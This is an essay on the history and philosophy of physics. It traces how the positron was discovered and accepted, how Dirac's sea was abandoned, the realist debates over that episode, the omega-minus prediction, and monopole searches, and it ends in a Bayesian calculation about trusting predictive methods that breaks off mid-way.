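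At the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini had built a more efficient cloud chamber. An ordinary chamber takes pictures at random, and only about 2% of them show a cosmic ray. Blackett and Occhialini put one Geiger counter above the chamber and another below, wired to make the chamber expand only when both fired at once. Of their first 100 photographs, 76 showed tracks. By late autumn they had about 700, including 18 in which more than eight particles spread out from a small region, often in the copper coil around the chamber. In these groups, which became known as *showers*, about half of the particles curved one way and half the other.

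In a shower, physicists could tell which way particles were travelling without using a plate. If many tracks spread out from one point, the particles presumably came from there, so those that curve the opposite way to electrons are positive. An electron from elsewhere might by chance head straight for that point and look positive, and Blackett and Occhialini admitted that they could not easily calculate how often this would happen. But oppositely curved tracks were so common in showers that chance could not explain all of them. In February 1933 they reported 14 tracks that were "almost certainly" made by positive electrons. Their trigger favoured showers, because many particles are more likely than one to set off both counters. This would make showers seem more common than they are, but it would not change the direction in which an electron curves.

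They also connected the particle to the theory of Dirac, who was working nearby and calculated for them how quickly positrons should annihilate. He found that a positron would last long enough to cross a cloud chamber but not long enough to have been detected by other methods.

Many physicists now accepted the particle. Ernest Rutherford's colleague Ralph Fowler wrote to Millikan that Rutherford's laboratory had "capitulated". But Bohr still did not accept it. In a letter of May 1933 that Creţu quotes, Wolfgang Pauli recalled that in March Bohr had refused to consider a positive electron and had dismissed Blackett's evidence as "pathological photographs". In April Bohr wrote that it would be a long time before anyone could be certain whether positive electrons existed.

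### Making positrons

More cosmic-ray pictures would only partly have answered Bohr. Physicists disagreed about what cosmic rays were, and they couldn't choose the rays' energy or turn them off. After his doctorate, Anderson had wanted to send gamma rays of known energy from a radioactive source into a cloud chamber, but Millikan had him work on cosmic rays instead. In the 1979 interview, Anderson said he was "quite sure" that the gamma-ray experiment would have found the positron sooner, because he would have known what was entering the chamber.

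In March 1933 Lise Meitner and Kurt Philipp in Berlin, and James Chadwick, Blackett and Occhialini in Cambridge, repeated the Paris experiment with small changes and identified the oddly curved tracks as positrons. The Cambridge group put a metal plate in the particles' path, as Anderson had, and confirmed that the particles were moving away from the lead target next to the source.

Nobody yet knew whether the neutrons or the gamma rays were producing the positrons. Within weeks, Curie and Joliot found that it was the gamma rays. When they replaced the lead target with aluminium, the number of positrons fell sharply relative to electrons, so the positrons were coming from the lead. They then put another 2 cm of lead between the source and the target, which stops many gamma rays but few neutrons, and again there were far fewer positrons. By May four laboratories had made positrons using gamma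 rays from a thorium source, with no need for neutrons.

Physicists could not run checks like these on a cosmic-ray photograph. An air current or a reversed film might produce a false positron track, but neither error would depend on whether the target was lead or aluminium.

Physicists could also use known gamma-ray energies to estimate the positron's mass much more closely. Curie and Joliot proposed that a gamma ray passing near a heavy nucleus turns into an electron and a positron. (Dirac's own process had required two gamma rays.) If the two particles have equal masses, creating them takes 1.02 MeV, and the rest can become kinetic energy. The thorium gamma rays had 2.65 MeV, so no positron from them should have more than 1.63 MeV. The measured energies stayed within this limit. If the positron had been as heavy as Anderson's upper limit allowed, creating it with an electron would have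 taken over 10 MeV, so the thorium source could not have produced any. Even if all 2.65 MeV went into creating the two particles, the positive one could be no heavier than about four electrons. This reasoning assumes that energy is conserved, which Bohr was then prepared to doubt in some nuclear processes.

### "Even if the positive electron exist"

Pauli had a different objection. In April 1933 he wrote to Blackett that he did not believe in Dirac's holes "even if the positive electron exist", and he told Dirac much the same on 1 May.

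Pauli briefly had an alternative to Dirac's holes. Walter Elsasser had suggested that the positron might have a spin of 0 or 1 instead of the electron's one half. Dirac's holes had to have spin one half, so such a particle could not be one of them. Pauli saw advantages in this for nuclear physics. If a proton could turn into a neutron and a positron, and protons and neutrons both have spin one half, angular momentum would balance only if the positron's spin were a whole number. He also disliked the way hole theory treated positive and negative charge alike in its laws and put the difference between them into the initial state of the world. In June he told Werner Heisenberg that he liked Elsasser's idea partly because it would cause difficulties for Dirac's theory. By mid-July he had given up the idea, though he still did not accept holes.

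The photographs could not settle the particle's spin, since a curved track gives the charge and momentum but no direct evidence of spin. Pair creation gave better evidence. A gamma ray has whole-number spin, so if it turns into an electron and one other particle, the other particle should have half-integer spin, as the electron does. When Blackett argued for a spin of one half at the Solvay Conference in October 1933, Bohr answered that the nearby nucleus might also help balance the angular momentum. Bohr now accepted Blackett's conclusion about the charge, but Pauli thought the charge was no more certain than the spin.

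Historians often date the positron's acceptance to this conference, but Creţu shows that the discussions there were still quite hostile to identifying it with Dirac's particle. In the published proceedings Bohr praises the "wonderful confirmation" of Dirac's theory, but speakers could revise their remarks for months afterwards. The American Institute of Physics's *A look at the (relatively) rapid acceptance of antimatter* (2026) quotes Bohr conceding in late November that hole theory seemed to have reached "a preliminary harmonic conclusion". Opinion on the Nobel physics committee had moved faster. In March a report for the committee rejected Dirac's nomination, but by 25 September someone had added his name by hand to the committee's typed recommendation.

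### Prejudice, or good reasons?

Dirac later blamed the resistance on prejudice against new particles. Creţu finds this unconvincing, because Bohr and Pauli both accepted the neutron, and Pauli had himself proposed a new particle, the neutrino. She argues that they judged the positron by whether it helped with the problems they were working on, mainly the structure of the nucleus and beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron. They accepted the positron as they revised their views on those problems.

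She compares this with three earlier accounts. Norwood Russell Hanson held that physicists had discovered three particles, Anderson's, Dirac's, and Blackett and Occhialini's, and had yet to recognise that they were the same. Olivier Darrigol added a fourth, the particle with integer spin, and stressed how reluctant many physicists were to equate Anderson's particle with Dirac's. Roqué argued that making positrons in the laboratory resolved the disagreements.

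Roqué's explanation fits the doubts about whether the positron existed. After the spring of 1933 physicists could make positrons at will, and at Solvay Bohr was no longer complaining about pathological photographs. It fits the doubts about holes less well than Creţu's account does, because Bohr and Pauli still had those doubts in October, months after several laboratories had made positrons.

### A detector that did not need Dirac

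According to CERN's timeline entry *Carl Anderson discovers the positron*, Anderson decided after nearly a year's work that his tracks were anti-electrons. But he did not mention Dirac in his March 1933 paper. He suggested there that positrons come out of atomic nuclei, perhaps when a cosmic ray makes a proton swell to the size of an electron. In his paper that September, he mentioned Dirac's theory only as a possible explanation of why positive and negative electrons appear in pairs. Anderson had taken a course from Robert Oppenheimer at Caltech when the first papers on Dirac's theory were coming out, but said he had no idea what Oppenheimer was talking about. Oppenheimer recalled that he had discussed the possibility of such a particle with Anderson before the discovery but had not encouraged him to look for it.

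The apparatus didn't depend on Dirac's theory either. C. T. R. Wilson had developed the cloud chamber by 1912 (Blackett, 1948, *Cloud chamber researches in nuclear physics and cosmic radiation*). Anderson's argument relied on the law for how a magnetic field bends a moving charge, the fact that particles lose energy in lead, and measurements of how far protons travel in air. Someone who completely rejected Dirac's equation could have accepted all three.

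Blackett and Occhialini had more contact with the theory. At Solvay, Rutherford said it was in some ways regrettable that a theory of the positive electron had existed before the experiments began. He thought Blackett had done everything possible not to let it influence him, but that it must have had some effect. His worry is fair regarding how they interpreted the particle, but their evidence for its charge came from how tracks spread out and curved. Curie and Joliot had also recorded the oddly curved tracks, but believed ordinary electrons had made them.

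Anderson's chamber could also record particles that Dirac's theory gave no reason to expect. Cowan reproduces a 1931 track left by a particle too heavy to be an electron and too light to be a proton. It was a muon, which has about 200 times the electron's mass, and Anderson did not announce the muon's discovery until 1937.

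## What did the discovery confirm, and what did it leave unconfirmed?

Early in 1934, when most physicists had accepted the positron, Werner Heisenberg still called Dirac's theory of it "learned trash which no one can take seriously". According to Saunders's *The Negative-Energy Sea* (1991), three months later he had worked out how to keep the theory's results without the sea of negative-energy electrons. Textbooks still use the sea to introduce antimatter, but Saunders says nobody now claims it exists.

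Physicists still accept the positron, but they have abandoned the picture from which Dirac predicted it. Philosophers disagree about how much credit the rest of his reasoning, including the mathematics, deserves for the prediction.

### How physicists removed the sea

Removing the sea mostly meant counting something different. Suppose there are only two states an electron can be in, one with an energy of 5 and one with an energy of −5. Let $N$ be the number of electrons in the upper state and $n$ the number in the lower one. By the exclusion principle, each number is 0 or 1. If an electron's charge is −1, the total energy and charge are

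$$E = 5N - 5n,\qquad Q = -N - n$$

In Dirac's vacuum the lower state is full, so $n = 1$. Now count holes instead of negative-energy electrons, by writing $m = 1 - n$:

$$E = 5N + 5m - 5,\qquad Q = -N + m - 1$$

Apart from the constants at the end, electrons and holes now both have positive energy and have opposite charges. The constants are the energy and charge of the sea, and they are infinite because the real theory has infinitely many states. In 1934 Heisenberg, and separately Wendell Furry and Robert Oppenheimer, rewrote the theory along these lines. Physicists now subtract the constants, call $m$ the number of positrons, and define the vacuum as the state with no particles of either kind.

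Saunders points out that the subtraction is a real change to the theory. Before it, the total charge could never be positive, because every electron in either state contributed −1. Afterwards, a single positron has a charge of +1. The summary in Miller (2012), *Remarks on the Dirac theory of the positron*, shows that Heisenberg also wanted the theory to treat positive and negative charge alike from the start.

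The change from $n$ to $1 - n$ works only because a state can't hold more than one electron. Bosons are particles that don't obey this exclusion principle. Any number of them can share a state, so their negative-energy states would never fill up and there could be no holes. But bosons have antiparticles too, which hole theory couldn't explain. The positive and negative kaons, for example, are each other's antiparticles.

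Steven Weinberg published a derivation in 1964 that needs no Dirac sea and also works for bosons. Saunders explains that Weinberg looked for a quantum field that respected relativity and in which events too far apart for light to connect them would not interfere. Such a field has to combine a part that destroys particles with a part that creates them. Conservation of charge also requires that multiplying the whole field by a factor $e^{i\theta}$ change nothing observable. But if the destroying part gains $e^{i\theta}$, the part that creates the same kind of particle gains $e^{-i\theta}$, so the field as a whole doesn't change by a single factor. The field can meet both conditions if it destroys one kind of particle and creates a second kind with the opposite charge. For the electron field, the second kind is the positron.

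The sea had been useful in the meantime. Between 1930 and 1935 physicists used hole theory to calculate how electrons scatter off positrons and how light scatters off light. In 1934 Dirac worked out how the sea would respond to an electric charge, which led him to the idea that the charge physicists measure differs from the charge in the equations. That idea, *charge renormalisation*, became a standard part of quantum field theory.

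### Does the sea deserve any credit?

Scientific realists often argue that a theory's success in predicting something new would be a miracle unless the theory were at least roughly true. Critics answer that many successful past theories were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes a common realist reply, which is to credit only the parts of a theory that produced its success and to show that later theories kept them. For example, Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity but recovered Newton's law as an approximation within his own.

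Pashby (2012), in *Dirac's Prediction of the Positron*, argues that this reply has particular trouble with hole theory, because the theory that replaced it left out the Dirac sea, a "central, and essential" part of hole theory. In another passage, which Creţu quotes, he says that within hole theory "there could be no antimatter without the Dirac sea", since a hole has to be a hole in something.

Under one of several realist tests, proposed by Stathis Psillos, a prediction needed a hypothesis if the rest of the theory could not yield the prediction alone and no other available hypothesis could do the same job. Dirac's sea passes this test in 1931, when nobody had an alternative, but fails it by the summer of 1934, when Heisenberg had one. It would be strange if the sea deserved credit for three years and then lost it because Heisenberg published a paper. Timothy Lyons made a related objection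 to Psillos, that the absence of an alternative has no bearing on whether a hypothesis contributed to a derivation.

Peter Vickers suggested a different test, under which a hypothesis doesn't deserve belief if it contributed only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough. Perhaps all Dirac needed was the claim that the vacuum is stable and that enough energy can turn it into an electron plus a partner with the same mass and opposite charge. The Dirac sea implies this claim, and it remains true in quantum field theory. But the claim is almost the prediction itself. Every false theory that makes a correct prediction implies that prediction, so a realist who can fall back on claims this weak will never face a counterexample, but will also no longer be explaining why the theory succeeded.

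Pashby therefore seems to be right about the sea. Dirac's argument depended on it, and it is hard to find a weaker premise that would have led him to the anti-electron without more or less assuming that the particle existed. This counts against inferring from a prediction's success that the premises used to derive it are true. Anderson's lead plate and the gamma-ray experiments were still evidence for the positron, whether or not the sea existed. But they could not favour hole theory over the field theory that replaced it, since both imply that there are positrons.

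### Did the structure survive?

Some realists would give the credit to Dirac's mathematics. *Structural realism*, which John Worrall introduced into the current debate in 1989, holds that a successful theory's equations correctly describe how things in the world are related, even if the theory is wrong about what those things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* discusses Worrall's main example. Augustin Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an elastic solid, the ether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field replaced this picture, but Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects also follow from it.

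Much of Dirac's mathematics survived in a similar way. Physicists kept his equation, although Bacelar Valente explains that they now apply it to a quantised field of electrons and positrons. In the two-state example above, the old and new descriptions agree closely. In hole theory, making a pair means lifting one electron from −5 to 5, which takes an energy of 10. In the new version, it means creating two particles with an energy of 5 each, which also takes 10. $N + n$ stays the same when the electron moves up, and $N - m$ stays the same when a pair appears. These are the same law because $m = 1 - n$. Someone who believed only in the relations could have kept most of their beliefs in 1934.

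Glick argues in *The Ontology of Quantum Field Theory* that if structure alone is responsible for a theory's success, structural realists should expect physicists to eventually drop whatever else the theory says exists. The Dirac sea fits this expectation well, since physicists did drop it.

But the structure that survived was not enough to produce the prediction, because Dirac also needed the sea and some facts about matter. A structural realist could reply that a sea in which every state is full is also a kind of structure. This helps with electrons, but it is the wrong structure for bosons, which have antiparticles even though any number of bosons can share a state.

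Another difficulty, on Saunders's account, is that no particle in the modern theory is ever in a negative-energy state. The negative-energy solutions remain in the mathematics of the field, in the part that creates positrons, but a positron's states are just like the positive-energy states of an electron. A hole was by definition the absence of an electron from a negative-energy state, and the modern theory doesn't relate positrons to missing electrons in this way. A full vacuum would also differ from an empty one in practice, and Saunders asks what gravitational effect all the massive electrons in a full vacuum would have.

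To avoid these problems, a structural realist could claim only that some unspecified things exist and are related in some way that fits the equations. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that such a claim has very little content. Given enough objects, one can always define relations among them that have the required pattern, so if the theory fits the observations, the claim about hidden structure is almost automatically true.

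Structural realism explains well why physicists didn't have to redo all their calculations in 1934. It explains less well how Dirac could predict a new particle by relying on something that didn't exist, which is the question Pashby raises.

### Nine particles and an empty place

Dirac used so many physical assumptions that it is hard to tell what the mathematics contributed to his prediction. Philosophers who want to isolate the role of mathematics often look instead at the omega-minus, a particle that Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman predicted in 1962.

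By then experimenters had found dozens of new particles. Physicists sorted them partly by *strangeness*, a whole number they had introduced to explain why some of the particles lasted unexpectedly long before decaying. In 1961 Gell-Mann and Ne'eman independently proposed a scheme, the Eightfold Way, based on a group of transformations called SU(3). In this scheme, the transformations turn the members of a family of particles into one another, and the strong nuclear force acts on all the members in nearly the same way. The mathematics allows only certain family sizes, including 1, 8, 10 and 27.

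In the summer of 1962, physicists at a conference in Geneva heard about two new particles, which brought the known baryons (relatives of the proton) with a spin of 3/2 to nine. Nine is too many for a family of eight. They would fit into either a family of ten or one of 27, but a family of 27 would also need a particle with a strangeness of +1. At the same conference Gerson and Shoulamit Goldhaber reported that they had looked for such a particle in collisions between kaons and nuclear particles and had not found it. That left the family of ten:

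| Strangeness | Members known in 1962 | Mass (MeV, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | four Δ particles | 1,230 |
| −1 | three Σ* particles | 1,385 |
| −2 | two Ξ* particles | 1,530 |
| −3 | none, one place empty | 1,685 (predicted) |

Someone could almost predict the tenth particle from the table. The rows get shorter by one each time, and the masses rise by about 150 MeV. Gell-Mann calculated 1,685 MeV from a formula for how the masses should vary within a family. He also went beyond the table. He suggested making the particle by firing negative kaons at protons, and listed three ways in which it might decay. (Ne'eman had raised his hand to make the same prediction, but the chairman called on Gell-Mann, who was more senior.)

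In 1964 a team at Brookhaven followed this recipe and found the particle in a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. Its measured mass was 1,686 ± 12 MeV (Cheng, *On the prediction of the Omega minus baryon*), and it decayed in one of the three ways on Gell-Mann's list. Physicists took the discovery as strong evidence for the whole scheme. But as with the positron, they accepted the particle before checking all its predicted properties. Nobody had conclusively measured its spin until 2006 (Ginammi 2016, *Avoiding Reification*).

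### Why expect a particle in the empty place?

Urbain Le Verrier predicted Neptune from disturbances in Uranus's orbit. The philosopher Sorin Bangu argued in 2008 that the omega-minus was different, because no known particle was behaving oddly and Gell-Mann had read the new particle's properties off the empty place in his scheme. Bangu thought this required a *reification principle*: if one element of a mathematical formalism refers to something physical, then a formally similar element does too. Nine places in the scheme had known particles and the tenth was formally similar, so by this principle it had one too.

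Bangu did not think anyone could justify this principle. He wrote that relying on a correspondence between mathematical objects and reality "reminds us of numerology, astrology" and other dubious practices, and he accepted that the principle often fails. Ginammi discusses a case from the physics of magnets. To calculate the temperature at which a three-dimensional magnet loses its magnetism, physicists can treat the temperature as a smooth function of the number of dimensions, solve the problem for four dimensions, and work back to three. The same function also has values for 3.5 dimensions and even for $2 + 3i$, so by Bangu's principle magnets with those dimensions should exist.

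Ginammi thinks Gell-Mann didn't need the principle. A mathematical scheme can represent a group of particles even if some of its places stand for nothing. When physicists don't know whether a place stands for something, they can guess that it does, work out what it would stand for, and look. On this view the scheme is a "hypothesis generator", and physicists get from the mathematics to the world by interpreting it. Otávio Bueno and Steven French take a similar position in a 2018 book. They add that physicists had good physical reasons to take the empty place seriously, because related symmetries had already worked for other particles.

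This makes the prediction much less mysterious, but Tricard (2023), in *Symmetries as grounds for induction*, objects that it makes the scheme too flexible. If a family can have empty places, the Goldhabers' failure to find one particle should have ruled out only that member of the family of 27. Physicists instead rejected the whole family, so they must have been assuming that if the known particles belonged to a family, all its other members existed too.

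Tricard compares this to finding some volumes of an encyclopedia. If volumes 4 and 6 turn up and the set is complete, there must be a volume 5, and one can guess which letters it covers. But nobody could infer that a volume 12 exists just by writing a list with twelve lines. In the same way, he says, physicists had evidence that the nine baryons belonged to a family of ten, and they extended that pattern to the missing member. This is ordinary induction, with a symmetry in place of the usual resemblance between cases. It could have failed, because no family would have had the right size if experimenters had found 14 baryons of this kind.

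Some evidence counts against Tricard's strict reading. In a 1962 passage that Cheng quotes, Gell-Mann wrote that missing members would not necessarily prove the symmetry wrong, and might only mean that it was "badly violated". So he was willing to accept some gaps, as Ginammi would be, even though he and others treated the gap in the family of 27 as decisive.

Tricard also considers an objection that could have come from Dirac's work. Extending the pattern from the positive-energy solution to its negative counterpart gives particles with negative energy, which physicists usually reject. He replies that induction from a symmetry, like any induction, is reliable only if the pattern reflects a law. This is fair, but it wouldn't have helped Dirac in 1928, because he didn't know whether the symmetry between his solutions reflected a law.

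Cheng's 2026 account focuses on where the symmetry comes from. He calls the reasoning *possibility counting from symmetries*. Physicists first use a symmetry to classify what they have already found. The mathematics of the symmetry then gives a complete list of the possible states, including some nobody has seen. In quantum mechanics, anything the laws do not forbid has some chance of happening, so an unseen state on the list should eventually turn up. Gell-Mann had warned in 1956 that this step is "somewhat dangerous", since undiscovered laws may forbid that state.

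For Cheng, the important condition is existing evidence for the symmetry. The Eightfold Way had some. It had sorted the eight best-known baryons, and in 1961 Gell-Mann had used it to predict an eighth member for a family of seven mesons. Experimenters found that particle, the eta, the same year, although it did not decay as he had expected. Cheng thinks supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that would give every known particle a partner, never had this kind of support.

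He also stresses that physicists in 1962 were not yet convinced by the Eightfold Way. Some experimental results seemed to contradict it, and Gell-Mann had written up much of his own work in terms of a rival model by Shoichi Sakata, which used the same symmetry but had no place for an omega-minus. The prediction could therefore test one model against another without anyone having to believe beforehand that an empty place must correspond to a particle. Of these accounts, Cheng's seems to fit the events best, because it explains both why the prediction was reasonable and why physicists still needed the experiment.

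Cheng also counts the positron as a case of possibility counting, because Dirac's equation comes from the symmetries of relativity, which had plenty of evidence behind them. The comparison with the omega-minus is limited, because physicists could use that particle's nine neighbours to interpret the tenth place, while Dirac's extra solutions had no such neighbours. Interpreting them like the other solutions gives an electron with negative energy, which does not exist. Dirac had to find another interpretation, and he first chose the proton. Ginammi's point about interpretation therefore applies better to Dirac's case than to the omega-minus, the particle he was writing about.

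Finding the particle did not establish why it existed in either case. Gell-Mann had built his symmetry from imaginary constituents, to which he said he attached "no physical significance". An explanation for why baryons come in families of eight and ten came only in 1964, when he and George Zweig separately proposed that baryons contain three quarks. Gell-Mann doubted that quarks were real for several years afterwards. Physicists kept his symmetry as an approximation and found a deeper explanation for it, whereas they kept Dirac's equation but abandoned his mechanism. A correct prediction was a good reason to look for each particle, and the experiments were a good reason to believe in it, but physicists needed separate evidence to find out whether the theorist had been right about why it existed.

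## How much should one famous success raise trust in the method?

The 1931 paper in which Dirac introduced the anti-electron, now called the positron, is mainly about another undiscovered particle, the magnetic monopole. Every known magnet has a north pole and a south pole, and cutting it in half produces two smaller magnets with two poles each. A monopole would have only one. Dirac called this idea "in many respects comparable" with the one about negative energies, which had led him to the anti-electron. Anderson photographed a positron fourteen months later, but after 95 years nobody has found a monopole. Anyone who takes the positron as a reason to trust Dirac's way of reasoning also has to account for the monopole.

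### The other posit of 1931

An electron's wave function has a size and a phase at every point. The phase is an angle, like the position of a clock hand. Turning all the hands by the same amount changes nothing measurable, so only differences in phase matter. If one follows the phase round a closed loop in a magnetic field, it changes by an amount proportional to the magnetic flux through the loop (how much of the field passes through it):

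$$\text{change in phase} = \frac{e}{\hbar c}\times\text{flux}$$

Here $e$ is the size of the electron's charge and $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$.

Now imagine a sphere with a magnetic pole of strength $g$ at its centre. Start with a tiny loop at the top, slide it down over the equator like a rubber band, and let it shrink to a point at the bottom. The area above the loop grows until it covers the whole sphere, and the flux through it grows from zero to the pole's total flux, $4\pi g$. The change in phase grows in step. But the loop has now shrunk to a point, and the phase can't differ from itself at a single point. This is only consistent if the clock hand has gone round a whole number of times, $n$, and is back where it started:

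$$\frac{4\pi g e}{\hbar c} = 2\pi n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{n\hbar c}{2e}$$

Dirac got the same result by following lines along which the wave function is zero and showing that there is a magnetic pole wherever such a line ends. He knew from experiment that $\hbar c/e^2$ is about 137, so the weakest possible pole has a strength of $137e/2$, or $68.5e$. Two opposite poles of this strength would attract each other about 4,692 times as strongly as an electron and a proton do at the same distance. He suggested that this might be why nobody had ever separated such poles.

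The equation also implies that if even one monopole exists, every electric charge must be a whole multiple of some smallest charge. Physicists knew that charge came in equal units, but no theory explained why. Dirac had hoped to calculate the number 137, and he called the result "rather disappointing".

Dirac wrote in the paper's conclusion that "one would be surprised if Nature had made no use of it", where "it" is the generalised form of quantum mechanics that allows isolated magnetic poles. The conclusion doesn't mention the anti-electron, but CERN's timeline entry *Paul Dirac predicts the positron* attaches the remark to that particle, which makes it look like a bold guess that came true. Dirac's most confident sentence was therefore about a particle that nobody has found. Arthur Eddington, who reviewed the paper for the Royal Society, recommended publishing it but thought the new part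 unlikely to lead anywhere, according to the archive's summary of *Referee's report by Arthur Stanley Eddington* (1931).

Dirac's theory gave experimenters more guidance in looking for the anti-electron than for the monopole. It gave the anti-electron a definite mass, which fixed the energy needed to make one. It gave the monopole a magnetic charge but, as Mitsou (2026) points out in *Magnetic monopoles*, no particular mass or spin, so a search that fails at one mass doesn't rule out a heavier monopole.

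### Looking for monopoles

A monopole should be easy to recognise. According to Mitsou's review, a fast one with the smallest allowed charge would lose about 4,700 times as much energy in matter as an electron does. If it passed through a superconducting loop, it would also leave a lasting current that depended only on its magnetic charge.

On 14 February 1982, Blas Cabrera's detector loop at Stanford registered a jump of the size expected from a magnetic monopole. It was the only one in 151 days, and larger detectors never recorded another. A mechanical disturbance might have caused it. There have been other candidates. A striking track from a 1973 balloon flight was probably a platinum nucleus breaking up, and marks found in a plastic detector in 2006 came from a manufacturing defect. A signal recorded at Imperial College London in 1985 is still unexplained. Anderson's photograph of a positron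 also recorded a single striking event, but within a year several laboratories could make positrons whenever they liked.

The ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, has excluded monopoles with one or two units of magnetic charge up to masses of 3.7 TeV, nearly 4,000 times the mass of a proton. A smaller experiment there, MoEDAL, has excluded masses up to 4.2 TeV for some larger charges. These limits depend on calculating how many monopoles the collisions should produce. Monopoles would interact with light so strongly that the usual approximations for this calculation are doubtful. Mitsou therefore calls the mass limits indicative, though she also describes recent theoretical work that supports them.

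Monopole production can be calculated more soundly for collisions between lead nuclei, but these collisions reach much lower masses. They briefly produce the strongest known magnetic fields, which might create a monopole and its opposite from the vacuum. The MoEDAL team cut up an old beam pipe from another LHC experiment, CMS, scanned the pieces for trapped monopoles and found none. *MoEDAL search in the CMS beam pipe for magnetic monopoles* (2024) gives the strongest limits for charges of up to 45 units, but only for masses up to about 80 GeV. Banks (2026) reports in *CERN says Large Hadron Collider has 'exceeded every expectation'* that the LHC shut down for a major upgrade in June 2026. ATLAS will lose the detector component its main monopole searches relied on.

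Other physicists look for monopoles arriving from space. Abubakar, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *Timing-Based Search for Magnetic Monopoles with the NOvA Detector on the Surface*, looked for slow ones with a 14,000-tonne neutrino detector in Minnesota. An ordinary cosmic ray crosses the detector's height in about 50 nanoseconds, while a monopole at a thousandth of the speed of light would take a thousand times as long. They found no monopole tracks in 2,743 days of data. Cao, Aharonian and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Ultra-Relativistic Magnetic Monopoles with LHAASO-KM2A*, looked for monopoles moving at almost the speed of light, which should produce unusually compact showers of particles in the atmosphere. They found no excess of such showers in 1,439 days. At the highest speeds they considered, their limit works out to less than about one monopole per square kilometre of ground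 per year.

The searches count against monopoles that are light or common, but much less against those that grand unified theories predict. These theories treat electromagnetism and the nuclear forces as aspects of a single force, and in 1974 Gerard 't Hooft and Alexander Polyakov independently showed that such theories require monopoles to exist. Mitsou puts the mass of these monopoles at $10^{15}$ GeV or more, tens of billions of times the energy of an LHC collision. Only the early universe could have made them, and very few may pass near the Earth.

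### A short record

Other things that theorists have said must exist, or must happen, have had mixed fortunes.

| Posit | Proposed | Reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | 1846 | Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit | Found in 1846 |
| Vulcan, a planet inside Mercury's orbit | 1859 | Mercury's orbit turned slightly too fast | Refuted by the early twentieth century |
| Neutrino | 1930 | Energy seemed to go missing in beta decay | Found in 1956 |
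| Anti-electron | 1931 | Dirac's equation, with a filled sea | Found in 1932 |
| Magnetic monopole | 1931 | Quantum mechanics allows it, and it would explain units of charge | Not found |
| Higgs boson | 1964 | A theory of forces needed a way to give some particles mass | Found in 2012 |
| Supersymmetric partners | 1970s | A proposed symmetry pairs each known particle with a new one | Not found |
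| Proton decay | 1974 | Grand unified theories allow it | Not found, and the simplest theory refuted |

Le Verrier's predictions of two planets, Neptune and Vulcan, are a good warning against generalising from one success. In both cases a known planet strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, and he worked out what unseen mass could be responsible. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had given him. Le Verrier later applied the same reasoning to Mercury and proposed Vulcan, a planet even closer to the Sun. Many astronomers took the proposal seriously, and a few reported seeing the planet. But photographs of three eclipses between 1901 and 1908 showed nothing large enough to cause Mercury's deviation, which Albert Einstein explained in 1915 with his new theory of gravity. Le Verrier's reasoning failed for Mercury because it relied on Newton's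 law, which the discovery of Neptune had seemed to confirm.

Failing to observe an event can refute a theory that predicts how often the event should happen. The simplest grand unified theory, which Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow published in 1974, implied that protons last about $10^{30}$ years on average. A thousand tonnes of water contains roughly $3\times10^{32}$ protons, so a few hundred of them should decay every year. Physicists found no convincing decays in detectors of this size and larger, and by the mid-1980s they had given up that version of the theory. Other versions allow longer lifetimes, and some are still consistent with the present lower limit, which is over $10^{34}$ years for the most closely studied kind of decay.

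Supersymmetry is harder to refute because it doesn't fix the masses of the new particles it predicts. Many theorists expected the LHC to find some of them, since light ones would have helped explain why the Higgs boson isn't far heavier. The LHC hasn't found any, which is strong evidence against that expectation but weaker evidence against supersymmetry itself. The neutrino went undetected for over 25 years after it was proposed, but this didn't surprise physicists, who had calculated in the 1930s that it would hardly ever interact with matter.

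Half of the proposed entities in the table were later found, as was the omega-minus. The table can't be used to estimate a success rate, though, because it lists famous cases. It also mixes different kinds of reasoning. Neptune, Vulcan and the neutrino were proposed to explain observations that didn't fit existing theory, while Dirac reached the monopole by asking what the mathematics of quantum mechanics allowed.

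### One success and one miss

Suppose Dirac's way of reasoning produces true posits at some fixed rate $p$, and someone starts out treating every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. On average $p$ is then 1/2. A success is more probable if $p$ is high, so after one success each value of $p$ should get a weight in proportion to $p$. The chance that the next posit is true is the weighted average:

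$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p\,dp}{\int_0^1 p\,dp} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

After one success and one miss, the weights are $p(1-p)$, and the average is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p(1-p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 p(1-p)\,dp} = \frac{1/12}{1/6} = \frac{1}{2}$$

If the monopole is a miss, then, the two posits together leave trust in the method exactly where it began.

However, the monopole might still exist. Let $d$ be the chance that experimenters would have found it by now if it did. The probability of finding nothing is then $1 - pd$, and the chance for the next posit becomes

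$$\frac{1/3 - d/4}{1/2 - d/3}$$

If the searches were certain to find the monopole if it exists, so that $d = 1$, this is 1/2 again. With $d = 1/2$ it is 5/8, and with $d = 1/10$ it is about 0.66, barely less than if nobody had searched. Anyone who expects monopoles to have the large masses implied by grand unified theories should choose a small $d$, so for them the searches hardly offset the positron's success.

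The answer also depends on what counts as a case. Dirac's paper also proposed an anti-proton, which experimenters at Berkeley found in 1955. Two successes without a miss would raise the estimate to 3/4. But the anti-proton applied the same idea to a second particle, so it should add much less than an independent success would. Someone could also count Dirac's earlier, mistaken identification of the holes with protons. If that and the monopole are misses and the anti-electron is the only success, the estimate falls to 2/5.

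The starting point matters at least as much. A sceptic might expect one posit in ten to be true and give that opinion as much weight as ten past cases. One success would then raise the sceptic's estimate from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%.

### A case chosen because it worked

People cite the positron because Dirac's prediction turned out to be right, but these calculations treat it as an example picked without knowing the outcome.

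Suppose theorists have made 100 independent posits. If half of all posits are true, the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.5^{100}$$

which is 1 for all practical purposes. If only 5% are true, the chance is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

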